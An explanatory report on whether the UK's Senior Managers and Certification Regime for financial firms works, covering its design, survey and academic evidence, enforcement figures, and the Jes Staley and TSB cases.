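# Does the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime work? The evidence and the reforms

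## What is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and what was it meant to change?

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) is the UK's system for holding people in financial firms responsible for their own conduct and, if they are senior enough, for the parts of the business they run. The Senior Managers Regime covers the few people at the top of each firm. The Certification Regime covers staff below them who could do significant harm, and the Conduct Rules set basic standards for most of the workforce. Two regulators operate the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Banks and insurers are called dual-regulated firms because they answer to both regulators.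 Solo-regulated firms, such as asset managers and financial advisers, answer only to the FCA.

Parliament created the regime for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the discovery that bankers had been manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark used around the world. Few senior people faced penalties for either.

### Why penalties rarely reached the top

In July 2012 the two Houses of Parliament appointed the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, to find out why. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission put the peak cash cost of the bank rescues at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. It found that the people who had presided over the failures had mostly escaped accountability by saying either that they had not known what was going on or that a committee had decided. The Commission called the result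 an "accountability firewall".

The regulators lacked a way to connect a failure to a person. Investigators worked from the bottom up, and in a large bank, with its layers of delegation and overlapping committees, they seldom reached anyone near the top. The regulators could already impose very large fines and ban people from the industry permanently, and the Commission heard no case for adding to the range of civil penalties.

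Much of the blame fell on the earlier Approved Persons Regime, which required people to get the regulator's approval before taking up certain posts. The Commission judged it "a complex and confused mess". It mainly controlled entry, and once someone was approved, nobody had to write down what that person was responsible for. It also covered too few people at lower levels, so many of those involved in the LIBOR scandal fell outside it and beyond effective enforcement, while at the upper level it included many people who were not really senior decision-makers. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, said in a House of Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament as *Banking* (2013), that the system had not always managed even to control entry, and gave the example of the Reverend Paul Flowers, the former chairman of the Co-operative Bank.

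The Commission proposed assigning responsibility in advance. Each key activity and risk in a bank would belong to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or taking the decision to a committee. It reasoned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government broadly accepted the recommendations, and the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 put most of the new framework into law.

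### How the parts work

A senior manager is someone who holds a role that the regulators have designated a senior management function. These roles include chief executive, head of risk and head of finance, as well as some non-executive posts, such as the chairs of the board and of its audit, risk and remuneration committees. Before anyone takes up such a role, the firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies to the PRA, the FCA or both for consent, known as pre-approval. The PRA gave 1,130 approvals and the FCA 5,264 in the financial year 2024–25, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

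The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which records what the manager is accountable for. The firm must send in a new version whenever those responsibilities change significantly. Some responsibilities come with the role. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the holder of the Chief Operations function is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. Others, which the regulators call prescribed responsibilities, include outsourcing and the handling of whistleblowers. These can go to any suitable senior manager, but someone must hold them. The firm also keeps a management responsibilities map showing how all the responsibilities fit together, which should reveal any gap or overlap before something goes wrong.

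Under the Certification Regime, the firm rather than the regulator must certify, on appointment and again every year, that each person in a role that could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers is fit and proper. The Commission had called its version of this a licensing regime. The government changed the word because a licence would imply a grant from the regulator, the opposite of what the Commission wanted, as it explained in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013), reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The division was meant to free the regulators from vetting thousands of mid-level appointments so that they could properly examine the most important ones. This left firms with a lot of work. HM Treasury counted about 139,000 certified people in June 2025, holding some 262,000 functions. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending the certification requirement,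 as EconoTimes reported in *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

Regulatory references are meant to stop people with bad records from moving unnoticed between employers. A firm hiring a senior manager or certified employee must ask all relevant former employers for a reference that covers the previous six years and includes information about past conduct. Regulated employers must supply one.

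The Conduct Rules cover more junior staff than the rest of the regime does. They require staff to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open and cooperative with regulators. The FCA adds three more, on treating customers fairly, proper market conduct and, since July 2023, delivering good outcomes for retail customers. *Conduct Rules*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists four further rules for senior managers. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to ensure that it complies with regulation. They must also delegate only to appropriate people, oversee those people, and disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If a firm gives someone a formal written warning, suspends or dismisses them, or cuts their pay for breaking a Conduct Rule, it must notify the regulator.

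### What the regulator has to prove

The part of the regime that most directly answers the "I did not know" defence is the Duty of Responsibility, under which a regulator can penalise a senior manager for a breach by the firm. The FCA, in its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), gives the test in three elements:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
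3. The senior manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator must prove all three, so managers do not have to show that they took reasonable steps. An earlier finding against the firm does not bind a manager who was not a party to that case, so the manager can still argue that the firm broke no rule.

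The Commission had wanted something much tougher. Once a regulator had won its case against a bank and shown that a senior person held the relevant responsibility, that person would have faced penalties up to a ban unless they could show they had taken all reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now, in *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), questioned whether the Commission had considered the presumption of innocence in cases where criminal proceedings might run alongside or follow. The regime as first planned still included a "presumption of responsibility" of this kind. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it was dropped after many protests that it was unfair. The present duty replaced it on 10 May 2016, two months after the regime began.

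The retreat perhaps matters less than it seems for the second element, because a manager with a clear statement of responsibilities on file will find it hard to argue that someone else was responsible. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that argument would shift to whether the steps taken were reasonable. But the burden of proof matters most on that question, because the answer depends on judgement and often on what a busy executive knew several years earlier. Baker McKenzie also argues that the duty is not new in substance, because the old regime's principles already contained something close to it. If so, the new regime changed the standard for managers less than it changed the record of who has to meet it.

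### An invented case: the bank whose computers fail

Suppose that a bank moves its customers' accounts to a new computer system over a weekend. An outside supplier built the system and runs it. On Monday 400,000 customers cannot see their money, and the bank needs nine days to put things right. The FCA concludes that the bank broke its duty to keep adequate systems and controls. (The bank and its staff are imaginary.)

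The investigators begin with the responsibilities map and the statements of responsibilities. These show that the head of operations holds the Chief Operations function and is therefore accountable for technology. Another senior manager may hold the prescribed responsibility for outsourcing and be accountable for how the bank chose and monitored the supplier. The chief executive is not automatically liable for everything subordinates do, but delegated the project and had to oversee that delegation. The FCA will also read minutes and emails and listen to recorded calls to learn who ran the project in practice, which matters if, for example, a technology chief at the overseas parent company was giving the orders.

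For the third element, the relevant events began three weeks before the move, when a report from the supplier showed that engineers had tested only one of the two data centres at full load. The head of operations, who is not a technologist, asked the bank's technology manager whether this was a problem. He said no. She told the board that testing was complete, and the board voted to go ahead.

The FCA lists 18 considerations for judging conduct like this, and several count against her. She delegated to a suitable person but did little to check his answer. She received a warning and did not deal with it. She lacked the expertise herself but did not seek an independent opinion. The board's vote does not excuse her either, because the FCA considers whether a manager who joins in a collective decision first informed herself of the facts and then contributed with reasonable care.

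The answer would be different if she had brought in outside reviewers, postponed the move by a month and had both centres tested at full load, and the system had then failed because of a flaw that no sensible test would have exposed. The bank might still be fined, but she should not be, because she would be judged against what a competent manager would have done in that position at the time, not what would have worked in hindsight. If she had taken over the job only six weeks earlier, the FCA would also consider how briefly she had been in the role and how well her predecessor had handed over.

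The technology manager is not a senior manager, so he is subject to the Conduct Rules but not the Duty of Responsibility. A careless answer about the tests could breach the rule on skill, care and diligence. If his role is certified, the bank must decide whether he is still fit and proper, and a later employer in the industry should learn of any proven breach from his reference.

### What would count as working

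The regime began for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms on 7 March 2016. It extended fully to insurers in December 2018 and to most solo-regulated firms in December 2019.

In 2020 the PRA judged the regime against the two aims that regulators had set before it began, which were to make people in firms more accountable for their actions and to make it easier for employers and regulators to hold them to account. HM Treasury states the objectives more ambitiously, as less harm to consumers, stronger market integrity and sounder firms. A regime could achieve the regulators' aims without achieving the Treasury's. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the theory connecting them as a premise of the whole design: greater accountability among senior managers improves the "tone from the top", and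 the bank's culture follows.

Judging the regime therefore means asking whether firms have allocated responsibility clearly and to the people who really hold power, whether those people behave differently as a result, and whether this has led to fewer or smaller failures, such as insolvency, mis-selling or market rigging. Anyone with access to a firm's documents can check much of how it has allocated responsibility. Evidence on behaviour comes largely from asking people, and the PRA itself advised caution about a survey of regulated firms carried out by their own regulator. Managers can also change their behaviour without improving it, for example if they only keep fuller records in case of an investigation.

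The third step is the hard one because every bank entered the regime on the same day, so researchers cannot measure its effect on failures by comparing banks inside it with similar banks outside it. Comparing the years before and after 2016 also picks up the effects of many other changes. Banks were already subject to rules that defer bonuses and allow firms to cancel or reclaim them. Those rules were aimed at many of the same people for much the same purpose, and the PRA could not confirm from its data on pay cuts that the SM&CR had added anything. New capital rules for insurers, Solvency II, took effect in 2016, and the FCA's Consumer Duty, a higher standard for the treatment of retail customers, followed in 2023.

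The regime's staggered start is of limited use for measuring its effects. Insurers joined almost three years after banks, but their senior people were under a similar regime in the meantime, so comparing the two groups could at best isolate the effect of adding certification for the tier below. Solo-regulated firms joined later still, but a small financial adviser differs too much from a bank to be a good comparison, and the pandemic arrived about three months after they joined. Comparisons with foreign banks were also of little use to the PRA in 2020, because hardly any other country had several years' experience of such a system.

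Large failures are also too rare for their number to show whether the regime works. Suppose that a country with no accountability regime suffers a serious banking collapse on average once in fifteen years, at random. It would still avoid one in any given decade about half the time, so ten years without a collapse are weak evidence that the rules in force worked. Smaller breaches are more common, but their number is hard to interpret. If managers who fear for their own position look harder for misconduct, they will find more of it, so a rise in recorded breaches could mean either worse conduct or better oversight.

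## Has the regime changed how financial firms and their managers behave?

Regulators, the industry and academic researchers broadly agree that senior managers in banks and insurers now know what they are responsible for and keep better records of their decisions. The evidence that these managers also behave better is weaker. The evidence on the behaviour of the staff below them is weaker still, and less favourable.

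### What banks told the FCA

Three years after banks entered the regime, the FCA interviewed 45 people about how it was working. They came from 15 banking firms, large and small, and from trade associations, the two regulators and the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that promoted better conduct. The FCA published the findings in August 2019 in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. It did not check the answers against firms' documents, but firms gave similar answers and the FCA thought the results broadly representative of the sector.

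Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for. Many firms described stronger leadership on conduct and more detailed conversations about how staff should behave. Many managers were much less sure what would count as "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach, and they wanted more guidance. The FCA declined to write an exhaustive list of these steps, because no list could cover every situation and it wanted managers to do whatever they reasonably could.

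The results were worse for staff below senior managers. Most firms could not show that they assessed certified staff effectively or consistently. Many could not explain what a breach of the Conduct Rules would look like in their own business. This is a serious failing, because a firm that cannot recognise a breach cannot report it or mention it in a reference. Staff may not recognise one either. A mortgage adviser who has taken a general course on integrity may still not know which everyday shortcuts would break the rule.

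The FCA also heard that most firms had started trying to change their culture before the regime arrived. Past scandals, new pay rules and the separation of retail from investment banking had pushed them to, so the regime was only partly responsible for the change. The FCA thought the regime was mainly helping firms to improve their controls, which the firms expected to improve behaviour. Its head of enforcement, Mark Steward, took a similar view in 2020. According to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*, he said that people had first seen the regime as "a big enforcement stick", but that in practice it had led firms to repair their systems so that senior managers could see more of what was going on.

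UK Finance, the banks' trade association, welcomed the stocktake. Its *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime* called the introduction of the regime a "massive, but justifiable effort" that was paying off. UK Finance's own research, *SMCR evolution and reform*, drew on almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 banking institutions. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures*, that research found a real change in culture and in attitudes to risk among senior managers but less evidence of one among other staff. The regulator found the same gap, although its interests differ from the trade association's.

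### The PRA's 95%

The PRA's December 2020 evaluation used a wider range of evidence. The PRA surveyed firms and its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and examined its data on appointments, pay and misconduct. Of the 140 banks and insurers invited to take part in the firm survey, 120 replied. One part of the questionnaire went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime's introduction at the firm, and the other to the team that ran it. Among the senior managers, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, as did 96% of the teams. The PRA's headline figure of "around 95%" refers to these results.

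When the PRA asked senior managers about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, 83% reported a positive change and 14% reported none. Some of them, then, saw an improvement in the industry that they did not see in their own work or their immediate colleagues'. The PRA also asked which areas of the firm the regime had improved. Handovers came top at 94%, followed by compliance and ethics training at 85%. The figure was 71% for culture and 47% for whistleblowing procedures. The regime seems to have done most for things that a firm can fix by writing a better procedure.

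The PRA concluded that the regime needed no major changes, and most of its nine recommendations were plans to clarify something or to ask for more views:

1. Clarify what misconduct firms should report to regulators and include in references.
2. Consider stating the link between the regime and pay more clearly.
3. Remind the managers in charge of the regime within firms that they must make it work.
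4. Repeat that the PRA wants diverse senior teams, and look for better data on them.
5. Ask whether individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility support each other.
6. Clarify the rule that lets a stand-in cover a senior role for up to 12 weeks without approval.
7. Seek views on how firms allocate responsibilities, and on letting smaller ones file documents less often.
8. Make time-limited and conditional approvals easier to use. The PRA had given only 24 time-limited approvals in four and a half years, and no conditional ones.
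9. Consider listing in one place all the guidance on managers' responsibility for new risks.

### How much the answers are worth

The firms in the survey were answering their own regulator, and the people who replied for them were responsible for making the regime work. A manager who has spent four years putting it in place would find it hard to report that it achieved nothing. To answer the headline question, they also had to judge cause and effect, but they could not know how the industry would have behaved without the regime.

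The PRA also drew on the views of its own supervisors, about 70% of whom said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Although they worked for the regulator, they were noticeably less enthusiastic than the firms. The PRA also pointed to its letters to firms, which increasingly asked for a named senior manager to take charge of each important risk. Anyone with access to the letters could check this, but it is more direct evidence of a change in the PRA's behaviour than in the firms' behaviour.

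The best outside evidence came from the Banking Standards Board's annual survey of employees at its member firms. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. The rise deserves some weight because staff were judging their bosses, rather than managers judging themselves. But the range of people surveyed widened over the period, and a third still did not agree in 2019.

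The PRA's own data were the least favourable evidence in the evaluation. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking a Conduct Rule, and 104 about certified staff. There were some 7,850 senior management functions, so the 16 notifications amount to roughly one a year for every 2,200 functions. The PRA called the total number "modest", but accepted that it was hard to say what the right number would be. Senior managers may rarely break the rules, but under-reporting seems at least as likely an explanation, because the FCA had found a year earlier that many firms struggled to describe a breach.

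The evidence on references is also mixed. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said that the references they received were always or mostly good enough to help them judge a candidate, but most of the firms in the FCA's stocktake thought that the industry still needed to improve the quality and timeliness of references. The PRA heard that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on file. Lawyers and others in the industry have described people fighting to keep such comments out of their references, because one could end a career. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, reported that the risk of being sued led some firms to write vague, non-committal references.

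### Academic verdicts

In the best-known academic assessment, a 2022 article in the *Modern Law Review*, Eleanore Hickman analysed the regime's design, how regulators had applied it and whether regulation can change a culture at all. Her article is a legal argument and does not measure how banks behaved. She concluded that the regime could do a lot for banking culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back.

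Large companies had come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, so Hickman thought only personal risk would change managers' behaviour enough to shift a firm's culture. On that view the regime needs a credible threat, but the regulators had opened few investigations and imposed only one penalty, worth a fraction of the manager's annual pay. The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, made the same complaint more bluntly in *Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2023), which blamed the regime's failure on regulators who would not use their powers. But Hickman also recognised that a shortage of cases could mean the regime was preventing misconduct.

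She and Alan Brener, of University College London, then interviewed people who had put the regime into practice or were personally subject to it. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) gives only partial support to the earlier article. Interviewees appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. They described firms working intensely on the regime in 2016 and regulators later turning their attention elsewhere. The lack of enforcement seemed to matter little to them, except as a signal. This is some evidence against the idea that everything depends on penalties, although people who could be penalised may not be the best judges of whether there should be more enforcement.

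### Risk and misconduct, and the evidence from Australia

No published study appears to have measured whether the regime reduced risk-taking or misconduct at UK banks. An economist could compare them with banks in other European countries before and after the regime began in March 2016, but it would be very hard to separate its effects from those of the UK's vote to leave the European Union three months later.

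The closest thing to a second test is Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which began in mid-2018 and, like the British regime, requires banks to give specific responsibilities to named senior people. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations. The interviewees included people who reported to the accountable executives as well as the executives themselves, which makes the study less dependent on managers' opinions of their own conduct. It found that the law made executives feel more accountable, and that those who felt more accountable managed risk more actively and carefully. Earlier laboratory experiments had similarly found that people think harder about decisions they expect to have to justify.

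*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), an earlier account of the research, reports that decisions got made, problems got resolved, and senior managers consulted their risk and compliance staff more. Committees showed less groupthink because members knew that individuals would have to answer for the outcome. The benefits were greater at banks that had embraced the law than at less enthusiastic ones.

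This is better evidence than anything available for the UK on how accountability might change behaviour, but it relies on what people reported, and the researchers did not show that banks suffered fewer losses or scandals. The timing was also unusual, because the law was introduced during a major public inquiry into Australian banking misconduct. When a money-laundering scandal at the bank Westpac cost its chief executive and chairman their jobs in late 2019, other banks rushed to review their own controls. Canestrari-Soh thought that the law had amplified the response to such scandals, and that its effect might fade as people forgot them. The British interviewees who remembered the intense activity of 2016 seem to have seen something similar.

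### Recruitment and diversity

Fears that the regime would deter good people from senior jobs seem to have been exaggerated. Lawyers and compliance experts gave this warning as the British rules took effect in 2016, and Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some important bankers were even playing down their own importance. But in the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few mentioned trouble finding heads of operations, heads of risk or non-executive directors. Hickman and Brener had heard that candidates were asking for "danger money" to take senior posts, but their interviewees did not support these reports. Delays in approval caused more trouble, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries.

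These findings come from people who already worked in or around regulated firms. The samples would miss, for example, a technology executive who looked at the regime and decided not to apply to a bank. Both regulators did hear of difficulty recruiting from outside financial services, although the PRA noted that people with digital skills were in demand everywhere.

Several people also raised a concern about diversity with the PRA. A firm that wants its candidate approved quickly may be tempted to choose someone similar to the last person the regulator approved. The PRA replied that the fit and proper test does not require firms to replace managers with similar people, but it had too little data to say whether firms were doing so. It also found no evidence to support or reject the concern that the regime was deterring outsiders and so narrowing the range of people at the top.

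### Objections to holding individuals responsible

Some critics think the regime's approach itself could do harm, however well regulators apply it. Keller and Kokkinis (2022), in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, used research on organisational culture to explain how, though they did not oppose the regime or want Parliament to change it. They based their warnings on theory and a small number of enforcement cases, so the warnings need checking against what people in firms have reported since.

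Critics expected managers to put too much effort into recording decisions for their own protection. Of their objections, this one has the most support. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who "lawyer up", and in Australia the most common complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps. But the objection is hard to assess, because better documentation is also the benefit on which Hickman and Brener's interviewees agreed most clearly, and a manager's notes may look the same whether they were written to think through a decision or to defend it in an investigation.

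There is also good evidence of more caution, but not of excessive caution. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry, and some partly attributed this to uncertainty about what they were supposed to document. The FCA found that banks had tightened their approval of new products, and did not object as long as they struck the right balance. Banks had taken far too much risk before 2008, so some of this caution was surely intended. Showing that it had gone too far would require examples of good products or loans that banks turned down because a manager feared the consequences, and none of these studies identified any.

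Keller and Kokkinis also worried that staff would be afraid to raise concerns or admit mistakes. The evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Some firms told the FCA that an early culture of fear had largely gone by 2019, and the Australian researchers found little sign of excessive fear or stress. However, frightened staff may not tell a regulator that they are afraid.

Scapegoating is harder to judge. If a firm names one person in advance as responsible for an activity, it becomes easy to blame that person for a failure with many causes, some outside their control. The reasonable steps test should protect such a manager from a regulator's penalty, but it does not stop the employer from pushing the manager out to end the matter. Little published evidence shows how often that happens, and departures by agreement would leave little trace.

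The last objection is that many causes of misconduct lie in how an organisation pays people and distributes power, and a responsibilities map changes neither. *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads* (Kokkinis and Keller, 2026) provides some support for this, based on 29 interviews in 2022 and 2023 with current and former senior managers, regulators and others. It found that power still tended to sit with chief executives and the people who brought in the most money. A senior lawyer at a large bank described "rain makers" whose bullying the bank tolerated because of the revenue they earned. Other interviewees described middle managers who wanted to treat customers well until doing so conflicted with a sales target.

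One of the prescribed responsibilities makes a named manager answerable for the firm's culture, which arguably covers problems like these, but firms can turn that responsibility into paperwork. Keller and Kokkinis warned in 2022 that firms might come to treat compliance with the regime as the same thing as a good culture, and their later interviewees described constant efforts to formalise its requirements and tick boxes. One said of the way several organisations applied their internal rules that "if you're senior then it's fine", which is close to the opposite of what Parliament intended. Many of the worst stories were about interviewees' previous employers, so some may date from before the regime began.

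## How often have senior managers been punished, and what did the Jes Staley cases show?

Very few senior managers have been penalised under the regime. Sheen's 2020 article *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* cited a freedom-of-information response showing that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful action. That action was the 2018 case against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays.

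Lawyers expected many more cases. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and the law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, predicted further fines within 12 to 24 months. Another law firm, Linklaters, predicted an "imminent series" of cases in *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. But figures that the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained from the FCA show that between 2022 and October 2024 it took action in two senior manager cases and closed 28, or 93% of the 30, without action. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had just told a House of Lords committee that only a third of cases should end with no action.

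The table adds later figures from Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025).

| Period | FCA senior manager cases opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| January to October 2024 | 1 | 16 |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | not given |

The closures add up to 32, two more than the number of outcomes, and HSF Kramer does not explain the difference. Three of the seven newest cases concerned chief executives, but Ashurst suspected they ran smaller firms. In July 2025 the FCA had 22 open investigations into suspected breaches of the Conduct Rules, according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* (2025).

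The FCA fined 18 individuals and banned 21 in the year to March 2026, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). Those totals include cases unrelated to the regime, so they don't show whether the FCA's record against senior managers has improved since 2024.

### Conduct Rules cases and the missing Duty of Responsibility case

The known penalties under the regime are for breaches of the Conduct Rules. The Duty of Responsibility makes a senior manager answerable for a firm's breach, but no regulator appears to have penalised anyone under it in the ten years since it took effect.

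The PRA has brought several of the Conduct Rules cases. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. It later fined a Mr Hunter, a former bank chief executive who had at times also done the work of the heads of risk and finance. That was only the second case about a senior manager's "reasonable steps", according to A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*. The PRA also fined a Mr Hambro, a non-executive director of Wyelands Bank whose post did not need the regulators' approval, according to the same law firm's *PRA fines former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank*. The FCA's cases have tended to be about candour. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes action against a senior manager at BancTrust over what he failed to disclose, and argues that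 both regulators increasingly pursue such failures.

A count of cases under the regime slightly understates how often bosses face penalties, because the regulators have other powers. The FCA fined two Metro Bank executives for being "knowingly concerned" in the bank's breach of the Listing Rules, which govern what listed companies tell investors. The Upper Tribunal reduced their fines in *Craig Francis Donaldson and David Thomas Arden v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025).

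### The whistleblower letter

On 21 June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a shareholder. The writer raised concerns about a man the bank had hired, how Staley had handled those concerns at a previous employer, and the hiring process. A second letter on the same theme, apparently from an employee, arrived three days later.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) sets out what Staley did next. He saw that Barclays' whistleblowing policy might protect the second writer, so he did not try to identify that person. He thought the first writer was a malicious outsider, and on 28 June he told the bank's security team to find out who it was. The next day senior colleagues warned him that compliance staff might be treating the letter as a whistleblowing report, and he called off the search. On 8 July compliance staff told him that the allegations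 about recruitment looked unsubstantiated and that they expected to finish soon. Staley took this to mean the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and, without checking, told security to start again.

The PRA found that Staley had an obvious conflict of interest, since he was a subject of the complaint, and should have kept his distance from the investigation. It concluded that he had broken the Conduct Rule on due skill, care and diligence, and the FCA agreed. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income. After a 30% discount for settling early, he paid £642,430 in total, or roughly seven weeks' pay.

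The regulators' findings allowed Staley to keep his job. The Bank of England's 2018 news release said he had not broken the separate rule on integrity. Barclays stressed that the regulators were not alleging that he was unfit to continue, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA to fine Barclays boss Staley over whistleblowing conduct*. The regulators also made Barclays report to them every year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowers, and the responsible senior managers had to vouch personally for its systems.

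### The letter about Jeffrey Epstein

In July 2019 US authorities arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein on sex-trafficking charges, and newspapers reported his links with Staley. The two had met in 1999 or 2000, when Staley ran JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. On 15 August Jonathan Davidson, a director at the FCA, phoned Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins, to ask how the bank had satisfied itself about the relationship. The FCA's case was about the answer it received, and it never alleged that Staley knew of Epstein's crimes or took part in them.

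The fullest account of how Barclays wrote that answer is in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), a judgment of the Upper Tribunal, the court that rehears contested FCA and PRA decisions. Bob Hoyt, the bank's general counsel, drafted a letter for Higgins to send. An early version stated that Staley had had only occasional meetings with Epstein since Epstein's release from an earlier prison term. On 4 October Higgins read the draft to Davidson over the telephone, and Davidson asked whether the bank could say that the two men were not close. Hoyt thought this meant much the same and changed the wording. So the FCA had suggested one of the two statements it later called misleading, although Davidson was relying on what Barclays had told him.

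Hoyt sent the new draft to Staley on 6 October and asked him to confirm that it was "fair and accurate". He told Staley by telephone the next day that this was for Staley to judge. Staley approved the draft with one small, unrelated change, and Higgins sent the letter on 8 October 2019. The two disputed statements were these:

1. Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein. In emails, he had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA (2025).
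2. Their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". In fact they were in touch in the days before the bank announced his appointment on 28 October 2015. His daughter later passed on messages, as Banking Dive reported.

JPMorgan alerted the FCA to the emails in November 2019, and the FCA opened an investigation the following month. In its *Decision Notice* (2023), the FCA decided to fine Staley about £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal.

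### Why the Tribunal found him reckless

The FCA alleged recklessness rather than dishonesty. In this area of law, a person is reckless if he knows of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances as he understands them. Staley accepted that approving the letter would have been unreasonable if he had known it might mislead the FCA. The dispute was therefore over what he knew in October 2019.

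Staley argued that the FCA had asked only whether he had known of or joined in Epstein's crimes. He took "close" to mean close enough to have seen those crimes, and "contact" to mean meeting in person, which the two had last done in April 2015. He also pointed out that he had not written the letter, and that the bank's top lawyer had told him it should meet the FCA's needs.

The Tribunal rejected all of this. Even if the question had been narrow, the letter contained a denial that Staley and Epstein had been close, when they had been. Higgins and Hoyt could not judge whether Staley would have noticed any crimes without knowing how close he was to Epstein. They depended on Staley for that information, and he had consistently played the friendship down. The Tribunal found no evidence that Hoyt had told Staley "contact" meant a meeting.

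It concluded that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate. From that it inferred that he also knew of the risk, because any professional in his position would have seen that the regulator was likely to take the letter at face value. He also had a motive, since the truth would probably have led to an investigation and endangered his career, and he had no reason to expect the emails to come out.

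Staley broke the integrity rule because being reckless about the truth of a statement others will rely on shows a lack of integrity, even without dishonesty. He also broke the rules on being open with regulators and disclosing what they would reasonably expect to know. The Tribunal noted that it could have found those two breaches for carelessness alone.

In 2023 the FCA lost a recklessness case against three former employees of the bank Julius Baer. Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that acted for one of them, describes the case in *Upper Tribunal roundly rejects FCA's recklessness case* (2023). Under the test in that judgment, which the Tribunal also applied to Staley, someone who fails to notice a risk is not reckless, even if others would have noticed it. Recklessness was unusually easy to prove against Staley because the facts concerned his own friendship. It would be much harder to prove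 against a manager who passes on a subordinate's false assurance.

### The ban and the smaller fine

The Tribunal could only decide whether the FCA's decision to ban Staley was reasonable. It held that the decision was reasonable, given the seriousness of the breach, the 2018 case and Staley's lack of remorse.

The Tribunal could set the fine itself, and cut it to £1,107,306.92. The FCA had based its figure partly on share awards that Staley had earned but not yet received. In June 2023, after the FCA's decision, Barclays let those awards lapse. The FCA argued that they should still count, because otherwise people would have an incentive to contest cases in the hope that their employer would cancel their bonus and the fine would shrink. The Tribunal replied that the FCA could increase a penalty that was too small to deter, and that the FCA had not argued that this one would be too small.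 Without the shares, the basic figure was about £1 million, and the Tribunal kept the FCA's 10% increase for the earlier misconduct.

Staley did not appeal by the deadline, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put the fine and the ban into effect on 23 July 2025. The investigation had begun more than five and a half years earlier, and he had left Barclays in 2021.

The Tribunal also criticised the FCA, calling its approach "deficient". FCA staff had made no adequate record of either telephone call and had never put the question in writing, so the Tribunal had to work out years later what they had asked. A senior manager who kept such poor records about an important risk would struggle to show that he had taken reasonable steps.

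### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Both Staley cases were about a chief executive's own behaviour, and neither depended on a statement of responsibilities. The case against Abarca did depend on one, so it is a better test of whether the regime works as Parliament intended.

TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

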